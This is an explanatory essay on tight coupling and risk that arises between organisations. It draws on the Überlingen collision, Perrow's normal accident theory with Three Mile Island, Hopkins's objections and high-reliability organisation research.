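# Tight coupling and risks that arise between organisations: can any one organisation govern them?

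## What are tight coupling and interaction-level risk?

In the study of accidents, tight coupling is a connection with so little slack that what happens in one part of a system quickly and unavoidably affects another. Slack is anything that lets a system absorb a fault, such as spare time, capacity, stock or alternative methods. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the term tight coupling central to safety research with his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). The related term interaction-level risk means a danger that lies in how parts or organisations act on one another, and that nobody can find by examining each of them alone. Both ideas apply to power grids, financial markets and computing services, including infrastructure that AI now helps to run. A mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002, in which AI played no part, illustrates both.

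### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Their paths crossed at right angles near the town of Überlingen, on Lake Constance, and they collided, killing all 71 people on board. The airspace is German, but the Swiss air traffic service controlled it under an agreement with its German counterpart. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) identifies the Swiss service as Skyguide. One of its controllers, in Zurich, was responsible for both aircraft.

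Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the night from flight recorders, radar data and interviews in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The Tupolev was flying at 36,000 feet when its crew first called Zurich at 21:30:11 UTC. The Boeing had levelled off at the same height 21 seconds earlier, about 64 nautical miles away. The controller did not notice the conflict. His colleague had gone to rest, a night-shift habit that management had tolerated for years, and the controller was moving between two workstations to guide a late Airbus into Friedrichshafen. Technicians were also reorganising the control sectors that night. Their work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen, without his knowledge, and had disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres.

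The conflict alert at the German centre in Karlsruhe did work, and went off at 21:33:24, a little over two minutes before the collision. The controllers there tried to telephone Zurich eleven times but could not get through, and then watched the two aircraft collide on their radar.

Both aircraft carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). This device interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. At cruising height it sounds a warning 48 seconds before that moment. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. Two TCAS units coordinate with each other, so that if one crew hears "climb" the other hears "descend". The last minute went as follows:

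- **21:34:42.** Both units sound "traffic, traffic".
- **21:34:49.** The controller has now seen the conflict. He tells the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet and to hurry. The message takes almost eight seconds.
- **21:34:56.** As the message ends, the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second TCAS sounds "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing, whose captain complies.
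- **21:34:59.** A copilot with no duties on this flight, sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots, points out that TCAS says to climb. The instructor in command answers: "He is guiding us down."
- **21:35:03.** The controller repeats his instruction. He goes on to place the other aircraft on the wrong side of the Tupolev, then turns back to the Airbus.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich. The controller does not hear it.
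- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet.

The BFU found no relevant technical defect in either aircraft and no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, showed that the first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. This version of TCAS could reverse its advice during a manoeuvre, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its advice.

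### Coupling and complexity

Perrow described systems along two dimensions, tight coupling and interactive complexity. In his book, he calls tight coupling a mechanical term for having "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in Hidden Cove's *When accidents are normal*). A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or hard to grasp at the time. The opposite is a "linear" system, where one step leads to the next and people can see how.

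These definitions are loose, so it helps to have signs that an observer can check. Perrow lists several in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article summarising the theory. The ones for coupling can be reduced to four questions.

| Question | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Can the process wait? | No | Yes |
| Can the order of steps change? | No | Yes |
| Are there substitutes or other methods? | Only those that designers provided | Often, including unplanned ones |
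| Can people improvise buffers? | No, buffers must exist in advance | Yes |

In the last 36 seconds over Überlingen, the system was tightly coupled in every respect. The crews could not wait, because TCAS is designed for pilots who start to respond within five seconds. The steps had a fixed order, since an advisory leaves no time to check with the ground first. TCAS offers only vertical escapes. The controllers in Karlsruhe tried to improvise a buffer but could not get through.

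Five minutes earlier, the same two aircraft under the same controller had been loosely coupled. He could have turned either one or changed its height, in any order. Air traffic control normally keeps aircraft loosely coupled on purpose. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. That distance is slack, and the minimum that night was seven nautical miles, which two aircraft closing at about 700 knots would cover in 36 seconds. So a system can become more tightly coupled after it is designed, because people can use up the slack without noticing.

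Perrow's signs of interactive complexity are parts that sit close together or share connections, feedback loops, several controls that act on one another, and operators who must rely on indirect information about a process they only partly understand. A linear system has separate parts, single-purpose controls and direct information. Zurich had at least two of the signs of complexity. The controller and TCAS were both instructing the Tupolev's crew, and neither had information about the other's advice, because no automatic link carried TCAS's advisories to the ground. The controller's radar picture also refreshed only every 12 seconds. It first showed the Boeing's descent clearly at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision, when he was attending to the Airbus.

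Perrow crossed the two dimensions to make a chart with four quarters. Four familiar systems show how it works.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to isolate the failure. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A university is full of unplanned interactions, which people there rather value. It also has plenty of slack: another teacher can take the class, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant has the complexity without the slack. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems in this quarter of the chart.

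The chart has no units, and the placements are Perrow's judgement. How independent the two dimensions are is also debatable. Dulac and colleagues hold that tight coupling itself produces interactive complexity, since a part with close links to many others has more ways of affecting them. The dam is a fair counterexample to the claim that this always happens. Still, the two properties probably occur together more often than a chart with four equal quarters suggests.

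### Three kinds of failure

People tend to use the word "cascade" whenever several things go wrong at once, so it covers at least three kinds of event that need different remedies.

A **cascade** is a sequence in which one failure causes the next. For example, when one component of a dam gives way, its load shifts to other components, and they fail too.

A **common-cause failure** occurs when several parts fail at the same time because they share a supplier, a design or a model. The year 2000 computer problem was an example, because many unrelated machines had the same flaw in how they stored dates. A shared flaw need not start a cascade, however. Perrow notes that many systems failed that New Year, including cash machines and credit card systems, but that the failures stayed isolated.

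An accident can happen even when **every part works as specified**. Dulac and colleagues stress this possibility because Perrow's theory starts from failures. His "system accident", or "normal accident", is caused by the unforeseen interaction of several failures, each of which may be small. No part was broken in the last seconds over Überlingen, when two sound aircraft with working TCAS units flew into each other while each crew acted as its airline had trained it to.

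According to the US aviation regulator's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, one airline had taught its crews that the controller's instructions came first, and the other had taught that TCAS did. The German BFU's report, however, lists the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS advisory as an immediate cause. It also notes that the airline's manual ranked air traffic control as the most important protection but also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS advisory.

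The description fits the events in Zurich less well, because a good deal there was broken or missing. The controller spent time trying seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on a defective backup telephone line while the two aircraft closed on each other, which is a small cascade. A single maintenance job had disabled both the visual alert and the direct telephone lines, which is close to a common-cause failure. Real accidents are often mixed like this, but the distinction still matters because better telephones would not have resolved the contradiction in the cockpits, nor would clearer manuals have put a second controller in the room.

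### Risks that lie between organisations

The part of the accident that best fits the term interaction-level risk is that one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had given TCAS priority. If both had given the controller priority, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, because he had told its crew nothing, while the Tupolev descended. At the crossing point the Tupolev was 1,110 feet below that height, and the required vertical gap was 1,000 feet. This second case is arithmetic from the recorded heights rather than a finding of the investigators, and it assumes that the Tupolev would have flown the same path. If it is right, either rule would have kept these two aircraft apart, provided that both crews followed the same one.

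The BFU argues that the better of the two rules is always to follow a TCAS advisory, because the advisory sounds only when ground control has already failed to keep aircraft apart and there is no time left to discuss it. Even so, an inspector who studied only one airline's training could have found it unclear, or out of line with best practice, and still have missed how dangerous it was, because the danger depended on what the crew of the other aircraft had learned.

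This kind of risk can also arise when only one airline is involved. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller, while a nearby DC-10 was descending on the advice of its own TCAS. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, though the 747's final dive seriously injured nine people. Both aircraft belonged to Japan Air Lines, according to the FAA. The airline could not have removed the conflict between the controller's instruction and the TCAS instruction just by making its own training uniform.

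Who, then, could have done something? The answer depends on each organisation's reach, meaning the parts of a system that it can see, change and stop. The accident is unusually well documented in this respect:

- **Skyguide's controller** had both aircraft on his screen and could instruct both crews. He could not see the TCAS advisories.
- **The Karlsruhe centre** saw the conflict in good time and could change nothing. A general warning on the emergency frequency was technically possible, but the rules required its controllers to coordinate first with Zurich, which they could not reach. The BFU thought they were right not to try it, since it would probably have caused confusion and might have reached nobody.
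- **The two crews** could each change the path of one aircraft. Neither could see what the other's TCAS was advising, although anyone who understood the system could have inferred it.
- **Eurocontrol** had published clear guidance on following TCAS advisories before the accident, but only as a recommendation.
- **The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)**, the United Nations agency that sets standards for aviation, could change the rules for everyone. Its existing texts were incomplete and partly contradictory, and it had no means of acting on the night itself.

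No one on this list has both a full view of the danger and the power to stop it. The BFU addressed its recommendations to ICAO and to the Swiss, Russian and American aviation authorities. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that a Eurocontrol director saw the findings as a case for European rules with common enforcement.

Those recommendations also show that "govern" is too vague a word on its own, because it can mean **preventing** a failure or **containing** one that has already started. The BFU sought prevention when it asked the Swiss authority to ensure that at least two controllers were always on active duty in Zurich, so that somebody would notice a conflict in time to resolve it. The rule that every crew must follow a TCAS advisory is a form of containment. By the time TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft have already lost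 their normal separation, and the rule keeps that from becoming a collision. ICAO adopted stronger wording to this effect in March 2003, and it applied from that November. Containment does not depend on foreseeing every cause. As Dulac and colleagues remark, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting all the ways a ship might sink. A circuit breaker, which is a rule or device that automatically halts activity or cuts a connection when a limit is passed, works on the same principle.

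The third meaning is to **keep working** through the failure. The BFU wanted telephone systems that would automatically send incoming calls to the backup line whenever the main line was down, so that a centre under maintenance could still receive calls from neighbouring centres.

An organisation may manage one of these but not the others. ICAO could write a rule to contain a loss of separation but could not staff a night shift in Zurich. Skyguide could staff that shift but had no say over what a Russian airline taught its pilots. The general question is whether any one organisation can prevent, contain or keep working through a failure that arises between several of them, and, where none can, what people have put in place instead.

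## Why did Charles Perrow think some accidents cannot be prevented?

Perrow developed his theory from an accident at a single plant. On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost much of its cooling water, and about half of its core melted. Perrow wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it. Until then he had explained organisations mainly in terms of power, but Perrow (2012) recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* that he quickly decided something else explained this accident.

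The commission blamed many parties, and the operators most of all. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) argues at length against that verdict. He thought the operators had acted sensibly given what they could see, and that better training or equipment could not have ruled out the accident.

### The accident as the operators saw it

The plant used two loops of water to carry heat away from the core. In the primary loop, which ran through the core, high pressure kept the water from boiling. This water heated a secondary loop, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. The primary loop also had a pressurizer, a tank with water in its lower half and steam in its upper half. The steam cushioned shocks in the pipes. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve opened to let some coolant out.

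At about 4 a.m. the pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked inside a purifying unit and set off a false signal. Perrow counted four failures. According to Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a detailed summary of *Normal Accidents*, all four occurred within the first thirteen seconds.

| Failure | Effect | What the operators could see |
|---|---|---|
| The secondary loop's pumps stop | The reactor loses its normal way of shedding heat | The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically |
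| Two valves on the emergency water supply are still closed after maintenance two days earlier | The emergency pumps run but deliver no water | The pumps are running, and a repair tag hides one of the two lights that would reveal the closed valves |
| The relief valve opens and then sticks open | Coolant pours out of the primary loop | Nothing direct |
| The relief valve's indicator shows only that it has received the signal to close | The leak stays hidden | A light that seems to mean the valve has closed |

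The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes. The relief valve stayed open for about two hours and twenty minutes, and roughly a third of the coolant escaped through it. A hot drain pipe would normally have revealed the leak, but this valve had been leaking a little for weeks, so a high temperature in the pipe was no longer good evidence that the valve was open.

Meanwhile, high-pressure injection pumps had begun forcing cold water into the primary loop. The operators cut the flow back to about half, the decision that investigators criticised most. They did so because the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and their procedures required them not to let it fill. Without its cushion of steam, a shock wave could break the pipes. They also took the high level to mean that the core had plenty of water. In fact, water in the core was turning to steam, which made the readings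 misleading, and no instrument measured the level in the core itself. One would expect a leak to lower the pressure, but not to make the pressurizer seem too full. An official of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, blamed the operators but conceded that the indicators had given "a mysterious performance".

Steam bubbles then threatened to wreck the main coolant pumps, and the operators shut those down too, which further reduced the flow through the core. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. At one point the computer's printout ran an hour and a half behind events. A sharp spike in pressure appeared that afternoon, and one operator testified that "we kind of wrote it off at the time" as an instrument fault. Perrow thinks that was a reasonable guess, since several instruments were faulty. One supervisor remembered knowing that something unusual was going on,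 but said that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about".

Someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident, was the first to see what was wrong. Perrow reports this in a later encyclopedia article. It fits his view that the explanation the operators had already formed misled them, because the newcomer had the same instruments but no earlier guess to defend. It also shows that a person could understand the accident while it was still happening.

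### The argument in five steps

Perrow never set out his argument as a numbered proof, but it can be reconstructed as one.

1. Nothing in a large system is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail at times, so a big plant is likely to have several small faults at any moment.
2. In an interactively complex system, some of these faults will combine in ways that no designer foresaw. The possible combinations are too numerous to list, let alone to train for.
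3. People caught in such a combination will not recognise it. They will take it for a fault they know and act accordingly, which may make matters worse.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before they can correct their mistake.
5. A system with both properties will therefore sooner or later have an accident that defeats its safeguards.

The first step is hard to dispute, because Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves and its staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times for no good reason. To support the second step, Perrow points out that the nuclear industry trained operators only for accidents that the plant's designers had anticipated, which generally meant accidents with one main cause.

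The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* notes that two failures can interact unexpectedly without doing great harm if people have time to solve the problem. How much time they have depends on the design. In a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas Perrow gives 15 and 30 minutes for two designs from other firms.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, regardless of how often they happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes in the book. Piccard reports Perrow's estimate of 15 to 30 system accidents a year in American nuclear power, nearly all of them minor. Operators filed about 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year, of which perhaps 10% described accidents, and perhaps 5–10% of those were system accidents.

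The step from "possible" to "inevitable" also depends on how many years reactors run in total. If each year of running one reactor carries an independent probability *p* of a serious system accident, the chance of at least one in *n* reactor-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *p* is, but much more slowly when *p* is smaller. Over 10,000 reactor-years the chance is about 63% if *p* is one in 10,000, and only about 1% if *p* is one in a million. Perrow's argument, if sound, shows that *p* is above zero but gives no way to calculate it. His forecast of about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in the next five years did not require the theory, because he extrapolated it from the sixteen or more that had preceded Three Mile Island.

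### Central command and local discretion

Perrow also thought that such systems make impossible demands on the organisations that run them. Tight coupling requires central command, because only those at the top can see the state of the whole system. Events move fast and in a fixed order, so people need to follow rules worked out beforehand. But in a complex system, small faults can combine unexpectedly, and only people close to the equipment have a chance of understanding what has happened, so they need the freedom to depart from the rules.

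The rule about the pressurizer at Three Mile Island was this kind of central command. Operators with minutes to act could not debate the physics of a steam cushion. But the rule was wrong for this accident, and to find that out they would have needed the authority to break it and the time to think.

Combining fixed rules for known emergencies with discretion for everything else requires operators to know first which sort of emergency they are in. A member of the commission remarked that the operators had to decide whether to cut back the injection before anyone could know that it was the wrong decision. The rule that pilots must always obey a TCAS advisory avoids this problem because it applies to only one situation, which the people who wrote it understood.

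Perrow calls the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible", so he does not rule it out, and high-reliability researchers believe that some organisations come close. He found that risky systems usually erred towards central control, which designers and managers tend to favour anyway. The only clear solution he saw was to redesign the technology, which would make it considerably less efficient. His example was the Canadian type of reactor, reportedly more forgiving but far less efficient than the American one, which was a scaled-up version of a small naval reactor.

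### When safety devices cause accidents

Perrow argued that a backup, added in case a part fails, is also a part, with faults and connections of its own. The plant at Three Mile Island had installed the misleading light as an improvement after an earlier failure of the relief valve, so that operators could tell whether the valve was open.

A safety device caused the accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit. An advisory safety committee had insisted on adding a piece of zirconium sheet metal inside the reactor, and the piece never appeared on the blueprints. The flow of coolant tore it loose and carried it to a spot where it blocked the cooling, and part of the fuel melted. Perrow did not count this as a system accident because it had one identifiable cause.

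Backups are also less independent than they look. Suppose that each of two emergency pumps fails to deliver water once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a maintenance crew leaving two valves closed, they will fail together slightly more than once in 1,000 attempts, which is more than ten times as often. These numbers are invented, but closed valves did block the emergency water supply at Three Mile Island, where somebody had shut them while testing the emergency system.

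Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system, went further and argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. A backup adds complexity, and it can lead each worker to assume that somebody else will catch a mistake. Managers may also run the system harder because it has a backup, which uses up the added safety.

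Perrow accepts that backups prevent accidents and reduce the damage. The containment building at Three Mile Island held, but Perrow writes that the whole core could have melted and breached it if a newcomer had not realised what was wrong about two hours into the accident. So even if he is right that people cannot prevent every such accident, they may still be able to contain one, though that can also depend on somebody working out the problem in time.

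### Hopkins's objection

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins challenged the theory on its strongest case, the Three Mile Island accident. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that it was not, and that management failures, particularly in passing on information, explain it adequately. He adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that explaining the accident by management failures does this equally well.

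A good deal of evidence supports his argument. In September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, went through much the same sequence as Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection. The plant was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer sent by the manufacturer to investigate wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with similar equipment. The memo went from department to department for more than a year. When a colleague finally asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem", and the colleague could not tell which of two problems he meant.

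An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had independently described the same danger in a report. It reached the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977 and the manufacturer the following April. The President's Commission found that the regulator and the manufacturer had both disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions. It also found that some of the plant's emergency procedures were inadequate.

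Perrow had told this same story in 1981 and drawn the opposite lesson. His encyclopedia article of 2001 also answers the management explanation, without naming Hopkins. Taken together, his replies are these:

- **Warnings are too plentiful.** Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and only hindsight picks out the ones that mattered.
- **A warning is useful only to people who know that it applies.** The operators at Three Mile Island did not know what kind of accident they were in.
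- **The correction had dangers of its own.** After the accident the manufacturer told plants to keep the injection running. Several months later this proved dangerous at another plant, and the instruction went back to something close to the old one.
- **Investigations are biased.** Investigators find bad conditions at a plant after an accident and blame them, but do not look for the same conditions at plants that have had no accident.

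The first reply is weak here. Babcock & Wilcox's own engineers had written the memo and kept asking for an answer, so the company did not have to find it among 2,000 reports. A clear instruction would probably have kept the accident at Three Mile Island minor. The third reply is much stronger, because it means that even with all the time they wanted, the experts could not write a rule that was right for every leak.

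On the evidence, Hopkins is probably right about this particular accident, but Perrow could still be right that others of its kind will occur.

 The theory would then lose its leading example, however.

The warning also failed to pass between organisations. A plant may be tightly coupled inside but only loosely coupled to the manufacturer, the regulator and other plants. Perrow saw no easy remedy, because tighter links would flood everyone with signals, while "loose coupling muffles warnings".

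Hopkins had already made a broader case against the theory in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999). He objected that it covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly, seems to be wrong in crucial respects and offers little help with policy. He also thought that later attempts to add power and group interests had replaced the theory rather than extended it. Perrow concedes that the theory covers few accidents, since he calls system accidents rare and ordinary component failures vastly more common. He disagrees about power and group interests, which he thinks make accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems even more likely.

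Hopkins puts more faith in foresight than Perrow did. The blog post *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) describes his approach by discussing the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where the company had carried out formal hazard studies for some risks but not for others. In such a study, engineers systematically try to imagine everything that might go wrong and design against it. Perrow would reply, correctly, that nobody can imagine everything, but that does not excuse a company for not trying.

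### Can anyone test the theory?

In his encyclopedia article, Perrow says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not truly system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in every case. By contrast, MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* declared in 2000 that the four had borne out his warnings "perfectly". By 2012 Perrow had also classed the Fukushima meltdown and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as management failures. He also thought that many people had foreseen the financial crisis of 2008.

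Apart from Three Mile Island, the accidents he did count are less famous. They include several close calls at other nuclear plants, a chemical explosion at Texas City in 1969 that killed nobody, and some aircraft and shipping accidents. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl came two years later, but by his own classification it was not this kind of accident.

Perrow's explanation is that catastrophes also require a run of bad luck. After Bhopal, where a gas leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants in 20 years that could have been as deadly. None had coincided with the wrong wind, a crowded neighbourhood and a lack of warning. This explanation is plausible, and it also means that the theory's most alarming prediction, a catastrophe nobody could have prevented, has few if any clear examples.

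Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons why evidence may never settle whether Perrow's theory is right. A long record without a normal accident does not rule one out tomorrow, and whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the edges of the system. Three Mile Island illustrates the second problem. The accident was incomprehensible to the operators in the control room, but if the system also includes the manufacturer and the regulator, some of the people in it had understood the danger for more than a year. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because, they argue, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it were true.

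Perrow's later wording makes his theory harder to test. In 2012 he defined a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe". But in 2001 he had written that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard, so a strict reading of the definition excludes the accident that inspired it.

The narrower claim that more complex and more tightly coupled plants have more accidents is easier to check. Frederick Wolf tested it on American oil refineries. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) observes that there had been very few tests of any kind since 1984. Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) examined 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997. He treated a refinery's resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling, reasoning that a plant short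 of resources has less slack. He measured reliability by the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances. Resources and reliability were related, with a *p*-value of .01, meaning that a relationship at least this strong would appear in about one sample in a hundred if none really existed.

The design of Wolf's study cannot support the claim in its title. A *p*-value does not measure the size of an effect, and a correlation across refineries does not establish that scarce resources cause releases. More importantly, most accidental releases are presumably the ordinary component failures that Perrow distinguishes from system accidents. Hopkins would also expect a refinery short of money to leak more, so the result is not evidence for Perrow's view over Hopkins's. Wolf's most useful suggestion is that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the physics of a process.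 If so, managers can loosen it, and some of the accidents that Perrow regarded as built into the system depend partly on what a company is willing to pay for.

### From abandoning technologies to breaking up concentrations

Perrow based his policy on more than coupling and complexity. He ranked technologies by their potential for catastrophe, whether from component failures or system accidents, and by how much it would cost to do without them. Piccard reports that Perrow sorted them into three groups.

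| Policy | Potential for catastrophe and cost of alternatives | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

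Perrow put chemical plants in the last group although he considered them complex and tightly coupled, and the Bhopal disaster happened in December of the year his book appeared. His case against nuclear power has a different weakness. He argued in 1981 that nuclear power supplied about 12% of American electricity, and that other power stations had more than twice that much idle capacity. Many of those stations burned fossil fuels. As Piccard notes, Perrow's definition of high risk leaves out the harm that fossil fuels do in normal operation, because accidents do not cause that harm. Counting it would have made the alternatives to nuclear power look much more harmful.

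In 2001 Perrow also recommended less drastic measures: making operators bear the cost of accidents, moving plants away from cities, and separating hazards that did not need to be together, such as a reactor and the pool that stores its spent fuel.

His later book *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) moved from how accidents begin to why they do so much damage. The review in American Scientist lists three kinds of concentration: energy, such as dams and stores of explosive or toxic material; people living near these sites; and political and economic power, which Perrow saw growing in communications, finance and transport. Large organisations can resist regulation. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Thinking about disaster* (2011), Perrow wrote that he had come to see organisations as tools that people use for purposes far from their announced goals.

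This argument was partly a return to the analysis of power he had set aside in 1979, and it fits his own list of disasters better than the original theory does. If management failures caused Bhopal and Fukushima, it makes sense to ask who had the power to ignore the warnings. The argument also does not require anyone to prove that an accident was inevitable, because a smaller store of poison will kill fewer people whatever releases it.

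Perrow's preferred remedy was modularity, which means dividing a system into units so that a failure in one does not bring down the rest. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) proposed joining the units by monitored links and accepted that this would be less efficient. He thought the most important step was to give outsiders a larger role in investigating accidents, so that a dense network of independent organisations "keeps the risky system honest".

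It is uncertain how far the original theory applies to such a network. When the Y2K computer failures stayed isolated, Perrow concluded that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. Yet in the same article he describes how dioxins contaminated an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York. The accident was a simple component failure, but the organisations that had to deal with it then fought over its cause, the size of the risk, who was responsible and who should control the cleanup, and their failures cascaded. Perrow concluded that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident, just as a single organisation can.

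## Can a well-run organisation avoid such accidents?

Perrow worked backwards from accidents. In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead for organisations that might have been expected to have terrible accidents but had not. Its first members were Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. They called these high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run hazardous technology at full capacity with very few serious failures.

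### Carriers, radar rooms and a reactor

Aircraft carriers work despite high turnover and limited individual knowledge. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes ships with young, largely inexperienced crews, whose members almost all leave within about forty months. Probably nobody in the Navy knows every task needed to fly the aircraft safely.

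The landings show how the crew copes. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable, and machinery below deck brakes it. Separate teams must set four of these arresting engines by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can pull the hook out, and one set for too light an aircraft can let it roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship follow the settings over the communications net. Experienced crew members listen to what a visitor would take for chatter, waiting for anything that does not fit the routine.

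By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise. These took about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. If errors that serious were independent and occurred on average three times in a million settings, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%, so the true rate was probably lower. This is impressive, but it concerns one task that the crew repeats hundreds of times on a busy day. Perrow's system accidents come from combinations that nobody has seen before, and the landing record is weak evidence about those.

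The carrier also has more slack than it seems to. Some units normally work below capacity so that they can take over other units' tasks, and most officers can do several jobs besides their own. This slack costs money. To cut costs, the Navy shortened one carrier's training before deployment by two weeks, and the crew had to finish it during a demanding exercise. They managed it, but the researchers report that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

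Air traffic controllers stay much further from the limit by following fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how colleagues gather around a controller whose screen is filling up, help watch the traffic, and leave when it thins. The controller in Zurich had nobody to do this for him on the night of the Überlingen collision.

In *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, La Porte and Thomas (1993) describe the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, where their team spent more than 100 person-days watching people work. A radiation protection worker who saw a dangerous practice during refuelling could halt the job, and was expected to, even though a reactor at full power brought in about $2.4 million a day and managers were trying to cut one refuelling from about 90 days to 70. The plant also held itself to stricter standards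 than its regulator required. One manager greeted federal inspectors with a list of his four or five worst problems and invited them to check his solutions.

La Porte and Thomas do not present the plant as typical of those run by the roughly 70 utilities then operating American reactors. It was also prosperous. Under an agreement with the state, its owner could keep the revenue from running the plant above 58% of capacity, and the plant was running at about 90%.

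### Letting authority move

Perrow doubted that an organisation could combine central command with local discretion. The Berkeley group answered that it can switch between them. Roberts explains in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work, but in emergencies and very busy periods they pass to whoever has the expertise, regardless of rank. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must suspend flights without asking anyone if he sees a danger. His superiors may criticise his judgement afterwards, but they do not punish him for being wrong and often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

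Karl Weick, a psychologist who soon joined the group, added that shared training can partly replace central command, because people who have absorbed the same assumptions tend to make compatible local decisions. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later used the findings to advise organisations in general to look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch what is happening at the front line, prepare to recover from errors, and give expertise more weight than rank. Hospitals in particular have adopted this advice.

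This answers much of Perrow's argument, but the sailor mainly has the authority to stop things. He can use it without understanding the problem if stopping is safe, as it is while aircraft have enough fuel to circle. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such option, because a reactor's core still needs cooling after shutdown.

People also have to use the authority they have. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, notes that the sonar operator and a technician did not question their captain, although their jobs required them to. By its account, the submarine went from high reliability to low within hours.

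In most of these studies, the researchers chose organisations they already believed to be reliable, a weakness in design that Roberts acknowledges. Such studies cannot show which habits produced the reliability, because less reliable organisations may have the same habits. Perrow had made the opposite complaint, that investigators examine only the plants that have had accidents.

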